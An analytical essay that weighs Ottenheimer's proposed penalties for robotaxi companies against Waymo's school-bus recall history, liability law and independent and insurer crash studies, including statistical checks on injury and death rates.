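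The DMV can choose whether to use these powers, whereas Ottenheimer's triggers are automatic. According to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, the DMV says repeated or severe noncompliance "may" lead to action. No number of notices requires it to act. By June 2026 it had acted against only two companies, Pony.AI and Cruise.

People injured by a robotaxi can sue the company for negligence, as they could any other business, so the claim that people cannot sue is false. They can also sue under product liability law, which in California requires them to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Elaine Herzberg's family reached a settlement with Uber. Courts can order a company to show relevant code to the other side, usually in confidence, so Ottenheimer's complaint that nobody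 can know what the software decided is too strong.

A lawsuit needs an injury, and the San Bruno U-turn hurt nobody. Proving that software is defective takes expensive experts, which deters people with small claims, and a settlement may keep the evidence from the public. Civil law therefore works best after a serious crash, while Ottenheimer is mainly concerned with the warnings that come before one.

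### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars often stopped but set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm, a fault the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). One car in Austin did this while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six.

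Waymo told NHTSA that it had installed a software fix in every affected car by November 17, 2025. At least five of Austin's 19 violations came after an update meant to solve the problem, according to a news repost in techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. The district told Reuters that Waymo refused to stop.

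Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. The cars already had the update, so none were taken off the road for repair. Two more incidents occurred in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, and the NTSB is investigating them along with similar ones. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the installation date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

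The fix may have had some effect despite those later incidents. The period after it was longer than the part of the school year before it, and Waymo's fleet was growing, so the rate per mile could have fallen even as the count rose. Outsiders cannot check this because, as Bot Mutiny points out, NHTSA marks the total as confidential. Ottenheimer's public database would help. Still, if the fix had worked as Waymo promised, there should have been very few later incidents.

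The case contradicts his claim that people who report violations get nothing in return, since the recall came less than two months after the federal investigation opened. But the record supports his statement that there was "no way to verify patches work". The regulator was still asking whether the fault was fixed almost a year after the company declared that it was.

His own scheme would have penalized Waymo much more heavily. Nineteen tickets at $300 come to $5,700, which multiplied by 3,067 cars is about $17.5 million, before any escalation. If the 90 days had started when NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, they would have run out on January 15, the day after the second January incident, and Waymo would have lost its permits. Its cars would then have been off the road even at night and during the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Austin's request for a limit on hours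 was much better suited to the problem. It would have removed the danger to students with little disruption for everyone else, and California's new rules would let the DMV order such a limit.

### Leaving it to courts and regulators

The alternative to Ottenheimer's scheme is to rely on product liability and on recalls led by regulators. A company then pays for the harm it causes, whether it has ten cars or 10,000, and a court hears evidence about the cause before setting damages. Recalls also suit robotaxis because the company can fix its own fleet, while owners of ordinary cars have to take them to a garage, and some never do. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, grounding a fleet for a minor fault would send passengers back to more dangerous drivers.

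Pony.AI's crash is a good example of this system working. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Investigators found that a tiny rounding error could make the software wrongly detect that the car was out of place and shut itself off. The company corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the correction. Waymo has also restricted its own fleet while working on a fault that could lead its cars to drive into standing water on faster roads. By April 20, 2026, it had tightened their weather limits and updated their maps while it was still developing a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA.

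The weakness appears after the company says it has fixed a fault. According to NHTSA, another 2026 recall concerned cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo's cars entered another closure in November, after the company had restored its freeway service. This fault and the school bus fault both reappeared after the company had made corrections. An independent check before the cars return is therefore the best supported of Ottenheimer's proposals, and it does not require the multiplier. For school buses, an auditor could simply park a bus on a closed track with its lights flashing and see whether the car waits, much like the "simple tests" Ottenheimer recommended in 2018.

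Ottenheimer's proposal to prosecute executives addresses a gap left by recalls and lawsuits. Prosecutors in the Tempe case charged only the safety driver, and a robotaxi has no safety driver to charge. But "wilful negligence" would be hard to prove. Waymo knew in November 2025 that its cars had been passing school buses, and by the district's account it refused to keep them off the road at school hours. A prosecutor could cite this, but the company could answer that it had just updated every car and believed the fix would work.

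## Do the figures show that robotaxis are safer than people?

The case against grounding fleets depends on robotaxis being safer than people, and Waymo has published a lot of evidence that its cars are. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, or 841 fewer. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These figures include every such crash that involved contact with a Waymo, whoever was at fault.

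Waymo compares its crash rate with a human benchmark based on police crash records and estimates of how far people drive. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas Waymo serves, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes people fail to report. The resulting human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo.

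Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. A more important limit is that the benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about the driving that California banned in November.

### Studies by insurers and outside researchers

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). In their later study of 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

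The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of people driving in the same places. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. But its overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

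Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared Waymo with human drivers on liability claims, which people make against the party they hold responsible. For *Comparative safety performance* (2024), Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of human driving. In 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than the benchmark and no bodily injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a second study, which covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

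Waymo worked with Swiss Re on this research. Tilia Gode, who co-wrote the first study, is Waymo's head of risk and insurance. She told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" because insurers also pay them for reasons other than responsibility.

### Would a safe company welcome citations?

Ottenheimer argued with a reader about these studies in the comments on flyingpenguin. He wrote that if driverless cars were safer than people, manufacturers "would welcome traffic citations as proof". He concluded that they must expect to do badly, since they lobbied against citations.

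A company with a good safety record also has reasons to avoid fines and bad publicity, so a safe company and a dangerous one might lobby against penalties in the same way. The lobbying is therefore weak evidence of how well their cars drive. Citations are also a poor measure of safety, because police see only a small share of violations.

Ottenheimer also claimed that manufacturers "eliminated all four" of the things that citations create for human drivers: public safety records, insurance liability data, regulatory oversight and evidence for the courts. But all four still exist. Swiss Re's studies use insurance liability data, regulators have ordered Waymo off California's freeways, and people who sue can demand evidence.

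Since 2021, a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving their automated driving systems, and NHTSA publishes the reports with some details removed. One report from June 2026, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a speeding SUV hitting a Waymo that had stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

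Gaps in the federal rule support part of his complaint. The rule covers only crashes, so a robotaxi that runs a red light without hitting anything does not appear in the data. Companies also don't have to report how far they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but Cruise and Zoox, a smaller robotaxi company, did not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. The favourable results therefore apply only to Waymo.

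Ottenheimer also asked what data could refute him if he claimed that the fleet gets worse every year. Waymo's own figures can refute that claim. Subtracting its totals for the end of 2025 from those for June 2026 leaves about 54 injury crashes in 92 million miles, in the four cities that both sets cover. This is 0.58 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to the end of 2025. The estimate is rough because of rounding and changes in where the cars drove, but it shows no sign of a decline in safety.

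### A fault shared by 1,000 cars

Ottenheimer's best objection is that averages can hide a shared defect. He wrote that if 999 Waymos drive perfectly and one has a fatal bug, the average looks great, although all 1,000 cars may have the same bug. The example makes sense if the bug causes harm only in unusual conditions.

An average reflects the situations the cars have already encountered. A fault shared by all the cars might cause no crashes for hundreds of millions of miles, then cause many in one night if a city floods and every car there makes the same mistake. Waymo's margins of error treat crashes as independent, so they don't allow for a fault that causes many crashes at once.

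Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Some had blocked ambulances, and crash databases don't record patients who get worse while they wait.

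None of this makes the average wrong. Hundreds of avoided injury crashes are a real benefit, while a dormant fatal bug is only a possibility. Ottenheimer accused his opponent of arguing that nobody needs to investigate the Boeing 737 because planes crash less often than cars. But aviation has a low crash rate and thorough investigations, and robotaxis could have both too. Waymo says its crash statistics don't establish whether its cars are safe enough. It judges that before releasing new software, using its own tests and criteria.

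Mileage also becomes weaker evidence when the software changes, since a million miles with one version shows little about another that behaves differently. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) quotes Phil Koopman's suggestion that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, made a similar point to Sataua about Waymo's changing software. Waymo combines data from all its versions. It says this is normal in safety research and that recent driving makes up a large share of the total.

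Restarting the mileage count after each update would be practical for ordinary injury crashes. Waymo drove about 3.5 million miles a week in those four cities in early 2026. Human drivers would have about 13 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo would have two or three at its usual rate. If an update across the fleet made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the change would probably be visible within a couple of weeks. Deaths are too rare to check this quickly, and the check could miss a dormant fault.

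### Parking tickets and red lights

The reader, whom Ottenheimer calls Mark, pointed out that Waymo's roughly 300 cars in San Francisco averaged about two parking tickets each in 2024. By his figures, the city's other vehicles also averaged about two. Ottenheimer replied that if robots break parking rules as often as people do, they may also speed, run red lights and turn illegally just as often.

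Tickets per car are a poor basis for this comparison. A robotaxi works for much of the day and stops repeatedly for passengers, while many private cars spend most of the day parked legally. Waymo could therefore get as many tickets per car as private cars do while breaking the rules less often per stop. Parking also differs from stopping at a red light, because a robotaxi with no legal space nearby must either stop illegally or make its passenger walk.

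Ottenheimer reasonably called the idea "a plausible hypothesis to test", but then concluded that Waymo's cars are "likely even worse than humans" at moving violations. The crash data suggest otherwise. Over Waymo's mileage, people would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. That would be hard to explain if its cars ran red lights and failed to yield as often as people do. They can still be worse than people at obeying a particular rule, as the school bus violations suggest.

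He also wrote that police blamed Waymo for 13% of crashes and issued no citations. The lack of citations is a fair complaint, but the 13% figure is evidence in Waymo's favor. When two cars collide, at least one driver is usually at fault, so an average driver would be to blame about half the time. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

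### Comparing 9.5 collisions with 4.1 claims

Another commenter cited two numbers from the second Swiss Re study, 9.5 Waymo collisions and 4.1 human liability claims per million miles. Ottenheimer repeated them as evidence of "more crashes and less liability". But the first number includes every collision, whoever caused it, while the second includes only claims against the responsible party. Many of the collisions were also trivial. In 41% of the vehicle crashes Waymo has reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

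The commenter mentions two bodily injury claims against Waymo in the study's 25.3 million miles, or 0.08 per million miles. That is 92% below the human benchmark, so the human rate must be about 1.0. If the benchmark of 4.1 claims per million miles combines bodily injury and property damage, the human rate for property damage is about 3.1. An 88% reduction from that rate means Waymo had about nine property damage claims over the same distance.

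| Per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All collisions, including trivial contacts | 9.5 | No comparable figure |
| Property damage liability claims | about 0.36 | about 3.1 |
| Bodily injury liability claims | 0.08 | about 1.0 |
| Crashes a person would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's 11 claims come to 0.43 per million miles, 89% below the human figure of 4.1. The last row uses the IIHS results reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That row counts crashes regardless of fault, so biased liability decisions can't explain the difference.

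Ottenheimer makes a better point about rear-end collisions. Mark had argued that the car in front almost never causes them, and Ottenheimer answered that a car can cause one by braking for no reason. Waymo's advantage is much smaller in these crashes, and unexpected braking might be part of the reason. Even so, Waymo had only about half as many that caused injuries, 88 compared with the roughly 169 that human drivers would have had.

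Commenters raised two other fair complaints. Waymo won't publish who was at fault in its crashes because, it says, fault is a legal determination, yet in the same answer it cites Swiss Re's claims data. Its crash rates also leave out cases in which another driver swerves to avoid a Waymo and hits something else. Police data leave out the same kind of crash for human drivers, so the omission doesn't obviously favour Waymo, but nobody knows how common these crashes are for Waymo or for human drivers.

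The thread also disputes the use of private motorists as the benchmark, since Waymo competes with Uber and Lyft. The Swiss Re study says a ride-hailing benchmark would probably have a higher claim rate. If so, Waymo's advantage would be larger. For example, if the benchmark were five claims per million miles instead of 4.1, Waymo's reduction would rise from 89% to 91%.

One commenter asked why the researchers would avoid a comparison that made Waymo look better. Waymo says no public data cover the crashes and mileage of ride-hailing drivers well enough. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human Uber drivers, but only in San Francisco, and Waymo had reported only about one million driverless miles at the time. Private motorists are also the right benchmark for judging whether Waymo is safer than people in general.

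### Deaths

Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. Suppose a fleet had exactly that death rate, r. Its chance of driving m miles without a death would be e^(−rm). For 95% confidence that the fleet is safer, that chance has to fall to 5%:

m = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000119 ≈ 252 million miles

Waymo has now driven farther than that, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* says the first fatal crash involving any fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. Zipper counted two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles and wrote that the company was not directly responsible for either. In August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's latest figures, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the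 opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

If there were only two deaths through June 2026, the 95% test would require about 529 million miles. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, and two is too close to three to show whether Waymo is better or worse. Koopman estimates a clear comparison will take around two billion miles.

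Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is a worse record than average American drivers have, at about 80 million miles per death. But two crashes is a very small sample, and the comparison is unfair to Waymo. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes one death and the miles of both cars. Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even when another driver caused it. Ordinary drivers would also have a worse record if their crashes were counted this way.

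The national rate is also a poor match for city driving. It includes rural highways and freeways, whereas Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, as Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper. Lower speeds reduce deaths, though cities also have more pedestrians. If the right rate for Waymo's streets were half the national one, the distance Waymo would need to drive without a death would double to about 504 million miles.

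### Relying on companies' own reports

Koopman also points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there are fewer people in its cars to injure. This lowers Waymo's injury rate, but it can't account for most of the difference from human drivers. Airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo has passengers, and Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. Even if half of Waymo's miles everywhere were without passengers, and its injury crashes were divided by only the other half, the rate would double to 1.34 per million miles, still 64% below the human benchmark.

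The robotaxis' safety record also reflects the work of remote staff. Missy Cummings argues that a safety claim needs to describe this "human babysitting". Her objection matters more for claims that the software drives well by itself than for claims about a passenger's chance of injury, which depends on both the software and the staff.

Cruise's reporting of a 2023 crash is the best reason to distrust what companies report about themselves. Zipper recounts that California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the hit-and-run, in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The victim received a settlement of roughly $10 million. An account that left out the dragging would have hidden a serious failure of the robotaxi and made the hit-and-run driver seem solely responsible.

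Liu told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of driverless safety, partly because companies control what they share. IIHS has since published its independent study, but it relied on the companies' crash reports and Waymo's mileage figures. Waymo replies that it publishes its crash and location data, and that NHTSA can investigate inconsistent reports.

Dishonest reporting is unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage in injury crashes. The company would have had to hide about 840 of them, many involving other drivers or pedestrians who could go to the police, a lawyer or a reporter. The figure for serious injuries is easier to distort, because Waymo's percentages imply only three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms it, and Waymo lists the severity as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.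 If ten more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 78%.
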